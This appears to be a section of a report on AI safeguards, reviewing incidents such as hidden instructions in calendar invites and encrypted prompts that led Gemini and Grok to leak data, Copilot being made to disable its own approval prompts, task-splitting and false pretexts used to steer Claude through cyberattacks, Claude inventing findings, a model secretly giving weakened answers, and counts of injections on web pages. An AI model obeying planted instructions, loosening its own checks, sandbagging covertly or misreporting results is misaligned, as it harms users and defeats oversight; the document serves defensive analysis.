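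Miggo, a security company, demonstrated a flaw in Gemini by hiding instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. When the user later asked about the day's schedule, Gemini could summarise private meetings and put the summary in a new event (Android Authority, *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare*, 2026). The attacker therefore did not need a website to receive the data. An attacker could also create deceptive events, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*.

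A safeguard that inspected only web requests would have missed this leak. Ordinary permission checks could not stop it either, since the user was allowed to do everything Gemini did. A narrower permission might have worked, such as requiring confirmation before Gemini creates a calendar entry that other people can see. A user who asks what is on the calendar has not asked for a new entry. Google had mitigated the flaw by the time Miggo published its report on 19 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026).

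CaMeL's design avoids such gaps by checking every tool call. The second web request gets the same check as the first, and so does a calendar entry.

### Encrypted instructions in Grok

Adversa AI, a security company, found that encrypted instructions could get past the safeguards of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Of the seven flaws, this is the only one that its finder published before the vendor had repaired it. Adversa AI (2026) explains that filters classify text without running it, while Grok can decrypt the text with its own tools. Ball and colleagues' theorems concern a much stronger form of this problem.

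After decrypting the instructions, Grok could send the user's chats and personal details to an outside website. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that it gave no warning and did not ask for confirmation. By Adversa's own count, the attack worked in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%, but even 20% would be serious in a product with many users.

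The same technique also deceived the filters of Google's Gemini, which produced content they would normally block. But Gemini did not leak users' data because a fixed limit on its tools stops programs it runs from contacting outside websites, according to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* (2026). Adversa likewise recommends checking any tool request that uses fetched or decrypted material, and recording where the material came from.

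Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026 and tried again on 4 and 10 August. The Register reports that xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a repair, but SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) reports that the researchers had received no response. Adversa could still reproduce the attack on 19 August, and it published a description without the working instructions. Grok was still leaking data when Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) appeared the next day.

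xAI had received similar reports before. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes another researcher who said that the company had closed all of his reports as "Informational", a label for findings that a vendor does not treat as security flaws. Keeping the safeguards on the provider's servers is a disadvantage in such a case. Only the provider can repair them, and if it doesn't, users can do little except delete their data or stop using the product.

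### A setting the assistant could change

The flaw in GitHub Copilot was in a user-side control. Copilot normally asked the programmer for approval before running commands, but a setting in the project's folder could turn these requests off, and Copilot could change files in that folder without asking. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* reports that hidden instructions could therefore make Copilot turn off the requests and then run any command on the programmer's computer, including one that installed malicious software.

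As with a sandbox, this setting could safely stay on the user's side, but the agent should not have been able to change it. Embrace The Red found other files in the same folder that posed similar risks. Programmers often use several AI agents on one project, so a hijacked agent could also loosen another agent's settings.

Microsoft's fix requires the user to approve any change to settings that affect security, according to the security company Wiz. Embrace The Red would prefer approval for every change to a file. This would also protect files whose importance nobody has noticed yet, but it would produce many more requests and increase approval fatigue. Storing the security settings outside the folders that the agent can change would avoid the extra requests.

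Users also had to install this fix themselves. The CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists Microsoft's Visual Studio 2022 programming software as affected from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12. Anyone who postponed the update remained vulnerable after the details were public. By contrast, Microsoft had protected all its customers from EchoLeak before Aim Labs published its findings.

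### How long the repairs took

Repairs made on a server reach users sooner, but in these cases the vendors did not finish server repairs any sooner. Microsoft repaired the GitHub Copilot flaw 44 days after Embrace The Red reported it. OpenAI took about seven weeks to repair ShadowLeak and 81 days to repair ZombieAgent. Microsoft took about four months to repair EchoLeak, 135 days for Reprompt and about eight months for CoSnitch.

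These cases are too few for a general comparison, and some flaws are harder to repair than others. Microsoft was also already tracking the GitHub Copilot problem when it received Embrace The Red's report. But the figures qualify one argument for server-side safeguards, that the provider can update them at any time. The provider first has to understand the flaw and find a repair that doesn't break the product, and its customers remain exposed until then.

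During that period, customers depend on the finder staying silent and on nobody else discovering the flaw. At least two other researchers found the GitHub Copilot flaw independently. In its entry for CoSnitch, Microsoft credits three people, one of them its own employee, and states that nobody had exploited the flaw.

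## Attacks on deployed systems by real attackers

Criminals and spies have also got past AI safeguards, and some have done harm. The evidence is less complete than it is for researchers' demonstrations, because attackers do not publish their methods. Most accounts come from companies that have a reputation to defend or security products to sell.

### False video in a tax system

A tax authority in Shanghai used face recognition to check who was logging in. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, two people in China began a scheme in 2018 in which they got past the check by impersonating someone else. They created a shell company and used the tax system to send invoices to supposed clients.

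*Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a case in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how attackers used an app on their own device to present a generated video in place of the camera's picture. The face-recognition service accepted the video.

MITRE (2023) reports losses of over $77 million, while AVID reports that the pair collected $77 million. The amount lost and the amount collected could differ, since false invoices can total much more than anyone lost. The figure indicates the scale of the scheme better than the damage it caused.

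Here the safeguard was itself an AI system, which compared the face in a video with a stored one but did not verify that the video came from a real camera. Running the comparison on a better-protected server would not have helped, because the video would still have come from a device the attacker controlled. This is the mistake described in CWE-602, except that the system relied on the user's device for real camera video rather than for a password check.

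Protected hardware that signs each picture as it leaves the camera would have made the substitution harder, although someone could still hold a screen in front of the lens. The tax authority could also have used a check that did not involve the device, such as limiting what a new company may invoice until an official confirms that it does business. An AI provider that verifies users' ages from their faces has the same weakness.

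### Stolen keys to a protected server

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service runs OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E, on Microsoft's servers and rents out access to them. Its safeguards also run on those servers, as recommended. Classifiers check prompts and results for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The service also rewrites prompts to make them safer and monitors accounts for patterns of abuse.

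A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used the service anyway. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a federal court in Virginia, accuses the group of making thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented. These are Microsoft's allegations, not findings by the court.

The group got in using API keys it had stolen from several companies. An API key is a string of 52 random letters and digits that a customer's software sends with each request. There are more than 10⁸⁰ possible keys, so nobody could guess one, but the server treats anyone who has a key as the customer. Microsoft does not know how the group obtained all the keys. Customers sometimes publish a key by accident in a program's source code, and thieves have tools that search for these exposed keys.

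The group's software attached the stolen keys to its users' requests, which let people with little technical skill make images through another company's account. Microsoft says the group also designed the software to help users find ways past the content filters. The complaint also covers seven people who used the group's tools. Microsoft accuses four of making abusive images, while the other three gained access but did not appear to break the content rules.

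Moving the filters would not have stopped the group, because the missing check was on who was using the key. Microsoft advises customers to protect finished products with its identity service, which ties access to a particular user or program, but keys remain the default for most Azure services. Customers have some reason to guard their keys, because they may have to pay for what a thief does with them. The women in the images had much more to lose and no influence over how a company in Pennsylvania stored its key. This is a good argument for making the identity service the default.

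Microsoft lets some approved customers loosen the filters or switch off abuse monitoring, and it stores no prompts from those who switch monitoring off. A thief with such a customer's key would presumably get the same privileges. For other customers, Microsoft keeps prompts and results for up to 30 days and usually sends an email after confirming abuse. If the key was stolen, the email goes to the victim, who can at least tell Microsoft that someone else sent the requests.

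Microsoft's servers also put a label in each picture's file to show which service made it. According to the complaint, the group's system could remove the label and substitute its own. Because the label is stored in the file, it becomes a user-side control once the picture is downloaded, much as refusals do when a provider publishes a model's weights.

Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024 and went to court. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* reports that a court order let the company seize a website connected to the group. Some members then blamed one another, and people in the group's channels posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025, Microsoft named four people who it said appeared to live in Iran, Hong Kong, Britain and Vietnam. Unlike a filter, a lawsuit can reach the people who supply such tools, but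 it takes far longer than cancelling a key.

### The trade in stolen access

By 2026, criminals were stealing AI keys to sell and to use in other attacks. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), thieves want these keys because they can resell them or use them to run a model at someone else's expense. Using a stolen key also hides the thief's identity, because the provider's records attribute the requests to the key's owner.

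Stolen keys weaken account monitoring because the attacker's activity appears under the victim's account. One politically motivated hacking campaign lasted a month and used only stolen keys. In another case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used a victim's key for about three weeks while attacking other organisations, including a French retail chain. The provider can suspend the account, but that may also shut down the owner's product.

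Stricter logins reduce the problem but don't end it. After a user logs in, the service issues a temporary token that software presents in place of the password. Another ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software company and, over about 34 hours, copied more than 2,100 sets of tokens for Microsoft's login system, covering over 40 organisations. Tokens usually expire sooner than keys, so a stolen token exposes its owner for less time, but that may still be long enough for an automated attack.

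A Russian-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, used prompt injection to steal credentials from a company in the AI industry that ran automated evaluations in a sandbox. The attacker planted instructions that caused the sandbox to reveal the credentials it held, including the company's keys for several providers' models. The attacker used those keys to continue the attack, and later tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

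The attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says that every attempt failed and that the stolen keys came from customers' systems, not its own. Keeping the unreleased model on Anthropic's servers therefore protected it, but the stolen keys still let the attacker use models already on sale.

The evaluation company could have limited the damage by keeping its keys outside the sandbox, as the web version of Claude Code does with GitHub keys. Planted instructions might still have caused an agent in the sandbox to make unwanted requests, but the attacker could not have stolen the keys.

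### Fake programs on users' machines

Some criminals tamper with the software people use to reach a model. Anthropic describes websites that offered cheap access to several companies' models and persuaded visitors to install a program. The program, which often imitated a popular product such as Claude Code, copied the victim's passwords and login tokens. Cancelling the stolen logins worked only briefly, because the program sent the criminals new ones when the victim logged in again.

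A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, sold what it advertised as discounted Claude access, but sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole their Anthropic logins for resale. The customers had no reason to suspect that they were using a model without Anthropic's classifiers or monitoring.

A provider can do little about this from its servers. Its filters never receive requests that go to another company's model, and a thief's request with a fresh login can look like the customer's own. The provider might notice one account active in two distant places, though people who travel or use a VPN would cause false positives.

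A check on the victim's machine is more useful. An operating system can verify a developer's digital signature before it runs a program, which would reveal that a fake copy of Claude Code did not come from Anthropic. Victims have a reason to leave this check on, although it fails if someone who wants the discount ignores the warning.

### Users who deceive the model

An attacker may need only an ordinary account. Tay, a chatbot Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016, learned from what people wrote to it. Users got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. *Case Studies Page*, an older list of MITRE's cases, calls the attack "Tay Poisoning" because users had corrupted the material the chatbot learned from.

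Microsoft's chatbot Tay ran on the company's servers, where users could not edit its code. But Tay learned from anyone who wrote to it, so strangers could change how it treated everyone else. Microsoft needed a check between users' messages and what Tay learned from them. Running a separate copy on each user's device would have limited the damage to the people who caused it.

Talking to a current hosted model generally does not change it for other users, so attackers have to deceive it for their own purposes. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical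 manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The hackers claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The complete plan stayed in that software, on the user's side, and Anthropic's servers received only the separate tasks. Glukhov and colleagues had described this weakness in theory two years earlier.

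Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and testing a way into a target, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. People still chose the targets and decided which data to take.

Claude's refusals failed because they relied on an unverified claim. A model cannot tell from a conversation whether someone works for a security firm or has the target's permission. Providers can ask for proof, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their programmes for verified security professionals. That would stop many impostors, but a state could break into a verified firm and use its account. According to Anthropic's 2026 report, some groups already try to reach restricted models through AI vendors and trusted-access programmes.

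Anthropic eventually detected GTG-1002 by monitoring its sustained activity, which at its peak involved thousands of requests, at several operations per second. The model had not identified the attack when judging each task individually, and the group had already entered some of its targets' systems by the time it was detected. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

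If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider could have watched the requests or closed the accounts. Hosting the model on the provider's servers did not prevent the attack, but it made detection possible. Anthropic says it then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing systems to warn of attacks earlier.

Claude's errors sometimes hindered the hackers. It exaggerated its findings and occasionally invented them, for example reporting passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. These errors were a product defect, not a safeguard, and will probably become less common as models improve.

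Nearly everything known about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic, which names no victims and gives no evidence for attributing the campaign to China. Anthropic also uses its report to promote Claude as a tool for defence. The central account is still credible, since Anthropic is disclosing a failure of its own safeguards, but outsiders cannot check the 80% to 90% estimate.

### The Mexican government breaches

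A later campaign, against Mexican government bodies, left better evidence because the attacker left records of it publicly accessible. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found the records while looking for traces of hackers. They included long conversations with Claude. According to Claims Journal (2026), the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including tax and voter records, employees' login details and civil registry files.

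Gambit's first account described about a month of activity. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, a fuller report in April 2026 covered nine agencies and the period from December 2025 to mid-February 2026. Gambit's most quoted figure, 195 million identities and tax records, cannot be a count of living residents because Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants. Press reports differ on whether one person or a small group was responsible.

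Some of the supposed victims dispute the findings. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. Gambit published its research on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to seek attention. However, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the attacker had used or tried to use their models, and both banned the accounts.

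The attacker claimed to be working on a bug bounty, a scheme in which an organisation pays outsiders to report flaws. When the instructions included deleting records of the work, Claude replied that in a real bug bounty "you don't need to hide your actions". The attacker got past the refusals with another approach, although Claude still declined some later requests. Claude Code then ran about 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*.

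The model detected a good sign of criminal intent and refused, but Anthropic told Claims Journal that the attacker kept probing until something worked. An account-level safeguard could have paused access or sent the conversation to a reviewer after that first refusal. Most single refusals involve innocent people, so a provider should not do this after every one. But a request to erase evidence from a government's network is much rarer than a stray question about chemistry, and a stronger sign of criminal intent.

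Anthropic says that it uses such cases to improve Claude, and that Claude Opus 4.6 has probes that can interrupt misuse.

The attacker also used OpenAI's models. OpenAI said its tools had refused requests that broke its rules, but Gambit says ChatGPT gave advice on moving through the networks and avoiding detection. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* also reports that GPT models processed the collected data and wrote structured summaries in Spanish. OpenAI may have stopped the requests its safeguards detected and missed others. Because the attacker split the work between two companies, neither could see all of it, and better monitoring by one would not change that unless the companies shared what they found.

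Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, helped Gambit investigate an intrusion at a water utility serving Monterrey. Its analysts examined more than 350 of the attacker's files, mostly programs that the AI models had written. The attacker was already inside the utility's office network and had told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that linked the office network to systems for monitoring and controlling the waterworks, and identified it as a valuable target. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment.

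Claude then tried many likely passwords on the server's login page. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the industrial systems. The login page stopped an attack that neither the model's refusals nor the provider's monitoring had prevented. Access depended only on entering the correct password, so the attacker's intentions and arguments made no difference. It was still a weak defence, since it required only a single password, which Claude could have guessed.

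Dragos found no new attack techniques in the files. It says the models mainly saved time, producing in hours tools that would normally take days or weeks to develop. Claude wrote one 17,000-line program that used only publicly known methods. Gambit found evidence that the campaign had exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities, so fixing the agencies' own servers could have blocked parts of it whichever model the attacker used. Dragos argues that organisations also need to monitor their industrial networks. It sells that service, but the speed of the attack supports its advice.

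### Changes from the provider's side

The people who run a server can change its safeguards directly. The system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok is on the company's servers, where users cannot edit it. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that somebody had changed the prompt without authorisation and got around the company's review process.

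An earlier edit, in February, had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee for the edit. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

Keeping the prompt on a server did not protect users from these edits. Each harmful change reached every user at once, as a repair would. People running their own copy of a model would have kept the old instructions until they chose to replace them.

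The harm from the Grok edits was misleading or irrelevant text. When customers use agents, a provider can also try to influence what happens on the customer's computer. In December 2026, a developer in China reported that Alibaba Cloud's servers were sending instructions to his AI agent. He had been using the company's official command-line tool, which lets developers manage their rented servers and databases by typing commands. After about an hour, many of his requests began to fail, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

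Some of the error messages contained a long English text addressed to the agent. This was prompt injection, with the customer's own cloud company, Alibaba Cloud, in the position of the attacker. The text contained requests for the user's login name and email address, the computer's public internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's model, current task, instructions and limits. Alibaba Cloud needed none of this information to answer the developer's requests.

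The developer confirmed that the messages came over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, and he found nothing on his computer that could have altered them. A certificate proves who sent a message, but obeying the message can still harm an agent. He tested on only one machine, and another user could not reproduce the problem, but Alibaba Cloud then acknowledged the practice.

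The company described the messages as a countermeasure against automated abuse, meant to distinguish suspicious traffic from normal use. It said an agent's frequent requests had triggered the measure. This does not explain why the developer later received the same text after a single request. There is no evidence that any agent sent the information, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

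The countermeasure was also a poor way to catch abusers. The instructions appeared only when a request contained the exact text that Alibaba Cloud's tool uses to identify itself, and a slight change to that text produced an ordinary error instead. Because the user's software supplies the text, Alibaba Cloud was in effect relying on the client for a security check. Someone deliberately abusing the service could change the text, so the countermeasure would mainly reach honest customers using the official tool.

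In this case, the useful safeguards were on the customer's side. A sandbox that allowed connections only to approved addresses could have stopped an agent from replying, if the reply address was not on the list. CaMeL's planner would not have read the error message. An agent that asked before sending out login names would have given the customer a chance to refuse, unless approval fatigue had set in.

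The Grok edits and Alibaba Cloud's messages also call for different controls on the provider. xAI says the edits to Grok broke company rules, so xAI could reduce the risk by requiring a second employee to approve each change and by keeping logs that staff cannot alter. These controls would not have stopped Alibaba Cloud, because the messages were part of its security policy. Only people outside the company, such as customers, auditors or regulators, could object to that policy.

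According to The Hacker News, Alibaba Cloud has promised to use countermeasures only when it has conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts. Customers can check whether the prompts have stopped by inspecting the replies that reach their machines. Those replies don't show whether the company had conclusive evidence before it used a countermeasure, because the evidence and the decision stay on its servers.

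## Claude Fable 5: a server-side safeguard bypassed, withdrawn and strengthened

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 was for Project Glasswing, a programme for a small group of organisations that defend important software. Within three weeks, Anthropic had replaced one of Fable 5's safeguards, switched both versions off for every customer and prepared to bring Fable 5 back with a stricter filter. It could do this because customers could reach the model only through Anthropic's servers or those of its cloud partners.

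### One model with two sets of safeguards

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the server passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and notified the user. It did the same with suspected distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model to imitate it. Mythos 5 ran without the cybersecurity classifiers.

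False positives do less harm when flagged requests go to a weaker model, because a student whose biology question looks suspicious still gets an answer. Flagged requests to Fable 5 from developers' own software were instead blocked, with a reason given, unless the developer had set up the switch to Opus.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says it was much larger than in any earlier release. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only the harmless requests in the margin. At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A biologist would have triggered them far more often, since nearly all biology questions went to Opus.

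Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the cybersecurity classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, though UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic began storing all traffic to the two models for 30 days, including business traffic and traffic sent through other companies' clouds, to look for attacks spread over many requests. It promised to log every time a person read the stored data.

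### Limits that users could not see

Fable 5 also had a covert safeguard. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model gave deliberately weaker answers to requests about developing the most advanced AI systems, such as how to build the infrastructure for training them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Users could not tell when this happened because they still received an answer from Fable 5, with no notice. A deliberately poor answer looks much like an ordinary mistake, and users had no unrestricted copy of the model for comparison.

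Anthropic did this to avoid speeding up rival developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it worried most about rivals willing to break the terms. Secrecy also has a security advantage, since an attacker who sees a block knows to try again with different wording.

But secrecy is worse for honest users. Someone who sees a block can switch to another model, whereas an engineer misjudged by the classifier might spend days looking for a fault that Fable 5 was designed to introduce. Critics also objected to the purpose of the limits. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use the model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies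 use safety to justify monopoly.

On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limits visible. The system card, revised the next day, describes a replacement that still restricts these requests but no longer does so secretly. A classifier now sends them to an Opus model and notifies the user, as it does for cybersecurity requests.

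The critics learned of the hidden limits from a paragraph in Anthropic's 319-page system card, not by testing the model. A provider that published nothing might have kept such limits secret for much longer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that before the June shutdown even professional testers could not readily tell whether they were getting the new model or a weaker one under its name.

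### A disputed jailbreak

Soon after the launch, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained harmful material on cybersecurity and chemistry. He also published what he described as the model's system prompt. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic denied that the examples proved a real jailbreak and did not confirm that the prompt was authentic.

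Posted examples are weak evidence either way. An answer can look alarming but contain only textbook information, and it takes an expert in the subject to tell. The system prompt matters less because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not consider their disclosure a cybersecurity risk.

### Amazon's report and the export controls

In an incident with much larger consequences, researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, and the model then found several software vulnerabilities. For one of them, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The classifiers ran on servers, as recommended, but did not identify these requests as ones to block.

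On 12 June, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on both versions of the model. The order barred Anthropic from giving access to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived by letter at 5:21 pm and did not explain the security concern in detail.

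*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government's stated reason was that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, adds that the White House reportedly worried about China's access to the model.

The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic disabled both versions for everyone. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they sent requests. Its other models stayed available. A provider can switch off a hosted model within hours, but it can do so selectively only if it already knows enough about its users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider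 whether they need controls for checking nationality. Such checks could prevent another general shutdown, but many people would have to show identity documents to use a chatbot.

The organisations using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in important software also lost access to it in the shutdown. Some American organisations regained access on 26 June, before the public regained Fable 5. Mythos 5 could return first, despite having fewer safeguards, because it had few users and the government had approved them.

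### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow. It later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could also identify them. All eight models it tested on the single exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If this is correct, a Chinese model could already supply everything in the report, so withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep any of it from China.

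Anthropic later published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, based on the same four criteria as the Frontier Model Forum's draft. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do always gets the lowest rating. The scale compares a jailbreak with the tools available at the time, so a method of finding the software flaw Log4Shell would have scored highly in December 2021, when nobody had a tool for finding it, but would score zero now that every scanner detects it. Amazon's bypass would probably score zero as well.

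Anthropic's account has two weaknesses. Anthropic describes what Amazon's technique exposed as "routine defensive cybersecurity work", but its later list of uses includes exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. By that standard, the classifiers failed in one case, even if this gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic also compared models only on the flaws in the report. A bypass that exposes easy flaws in one test might expose harder ones in another, which may have worried the government.

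The two sides were partly judging different things, since the government had evidence that a safeguard had failed and Anthropic had evidence that the failure did little harm. A rule requiring withdrawal after any safeguard failure would be impractical, because UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a worse weakness than the one Amazon reported, in every system it tested. Anthropic similarly objected that such a standard would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers.

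Politics may also have influenced the order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the administration had been in conflict with Anthropic since February over military uses of its models, and that some observers saw the order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited it by calling Mythos too dangerous to release broadly. The government published too little of its reasoning for outsiders to know which explanation is right.

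### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the requests in Amazon's report and send them to Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models After Security* reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments.

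Anthropic reports that, in its measurements, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers one known technique, so it can't be used to predict how well the classifier would block a new one. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. In its independent July test, described earlier, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 among publicly known techniques.

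Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it did not say how much more often. The company's list classifies debugging and secure coding as benign, so nearly all blocks on that work are false positives.

Outside tests disagree about the size of the problem. Rentier Digital, a blog, reports results from BridgeMind, a benchmark project that tested Fable 5 again the day after its return:

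| BridgeMind test | Score before the shutdown | Score after the return |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 86.2 | 25.9 |
| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | 73.6 | 38.4 |

The server sent 9 of the 12 debugging tasks to Opus 4.8, and BridgeMind scored each of those as zero. Full marks on the other three would give a score of about 25, so nearly all the drop in score came from the switching rather than worse answers by Fable 5. The effect on a programmer would have been smaller than the drop in score, because Opus could still help. Because there were only 12 tasks, the share of similar tasks that the server would send to Opus could plausibly be from about 45% to 95%.

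*Claude Opus 5.5*, a post by the cloud consulting company Caylent, reports the opposite. False positives fell significantly in Caylent's own tests after Fable 5's return, though it also found that the classifier flagged harmless programming requests rather often. The two tests may have used different kinds of work or different versions of the classifier. Anthropic can change the classifier at any time, so outside tests go out of date quickly.

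Anthropic later used the same ability to reduce false positives in biology. After Fable 5's return, users had complained that it would not answer basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports that this cut biology requests going to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Questions about lab results or symptoms now usually reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not, so the model remains unsuitable for professional research in biology.

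Anthropic released the successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that it came with adjusted safeguards and new privacy protections for businesses, and that Mythos 5.1 was again available only to vetted partners.

### If Anthropic had published the weights

Anthropic could not have offered Fable 5 as a download while restricting Mythos 5. The two models share the same weights, so anyone who downloaded Fable 5 would also have had Mythos 5 and could have run it without the classifiers.

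If Anthropic had published the model's weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, it could not have recalled the model on 12 June or made everyone with a copy install the new classifier. An export order would have had to come before publication to have much effect.

On the other hand, nobody could have shut down a published model for all its users. A government could have ordered American cloud companies to stop running it, but a software company in Canada could have kept running its own copy. Customers of the hosted model lost access because of a dispute that most of them had no part in. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time government intervention had suspended general access to a model. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, sits on Amazon's board.

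Anthropic also could not have added hidden limits to copies of a model that people already had. It could have trained the model to give weak answers on some subjects before publishing it, but researchers could then have tested the unchanging file for as long as they liked and retrained it if they found a limit. Researchers testing a hosted model have to rely on what the provider discloses and on tests of a system that may change the next day.

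Anthropic's ability to recall its model also depends on nobody stealing it, since a stolen copy would have kept working throughout the June shutdown. According to the system card, a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not believe that such states were making this a priority.

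## How common the attacks are

Individual cases prove that attacks happen, but not how often. Calculating a rate also requires a total, such as the number of pages searched or requests handled. The best counts so far are of prompt injection, because researchers can find instructions planted on public pages.

### Hidden instructions on web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed count of prompt injections on the open web. The researchers searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. They used software to look for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and articles about the subject. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 in every million. Those pages were on only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate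 websites) in the sample.

At that rate, an agent that opened 1,000 random pages a day would come across an injection about once every four months. Real agents don't browse at random, and the researchers found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites.

Site operators had written 81% of the instructions, while comments and other posts by users accounted for less than 2%. The researchers also sorted the injections by apparent purpose, and some had more than one. This part of the study includes about 3,300 more injections found through two search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387.

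| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Making the AI produce nonsense or otherwise fail | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Revealing that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

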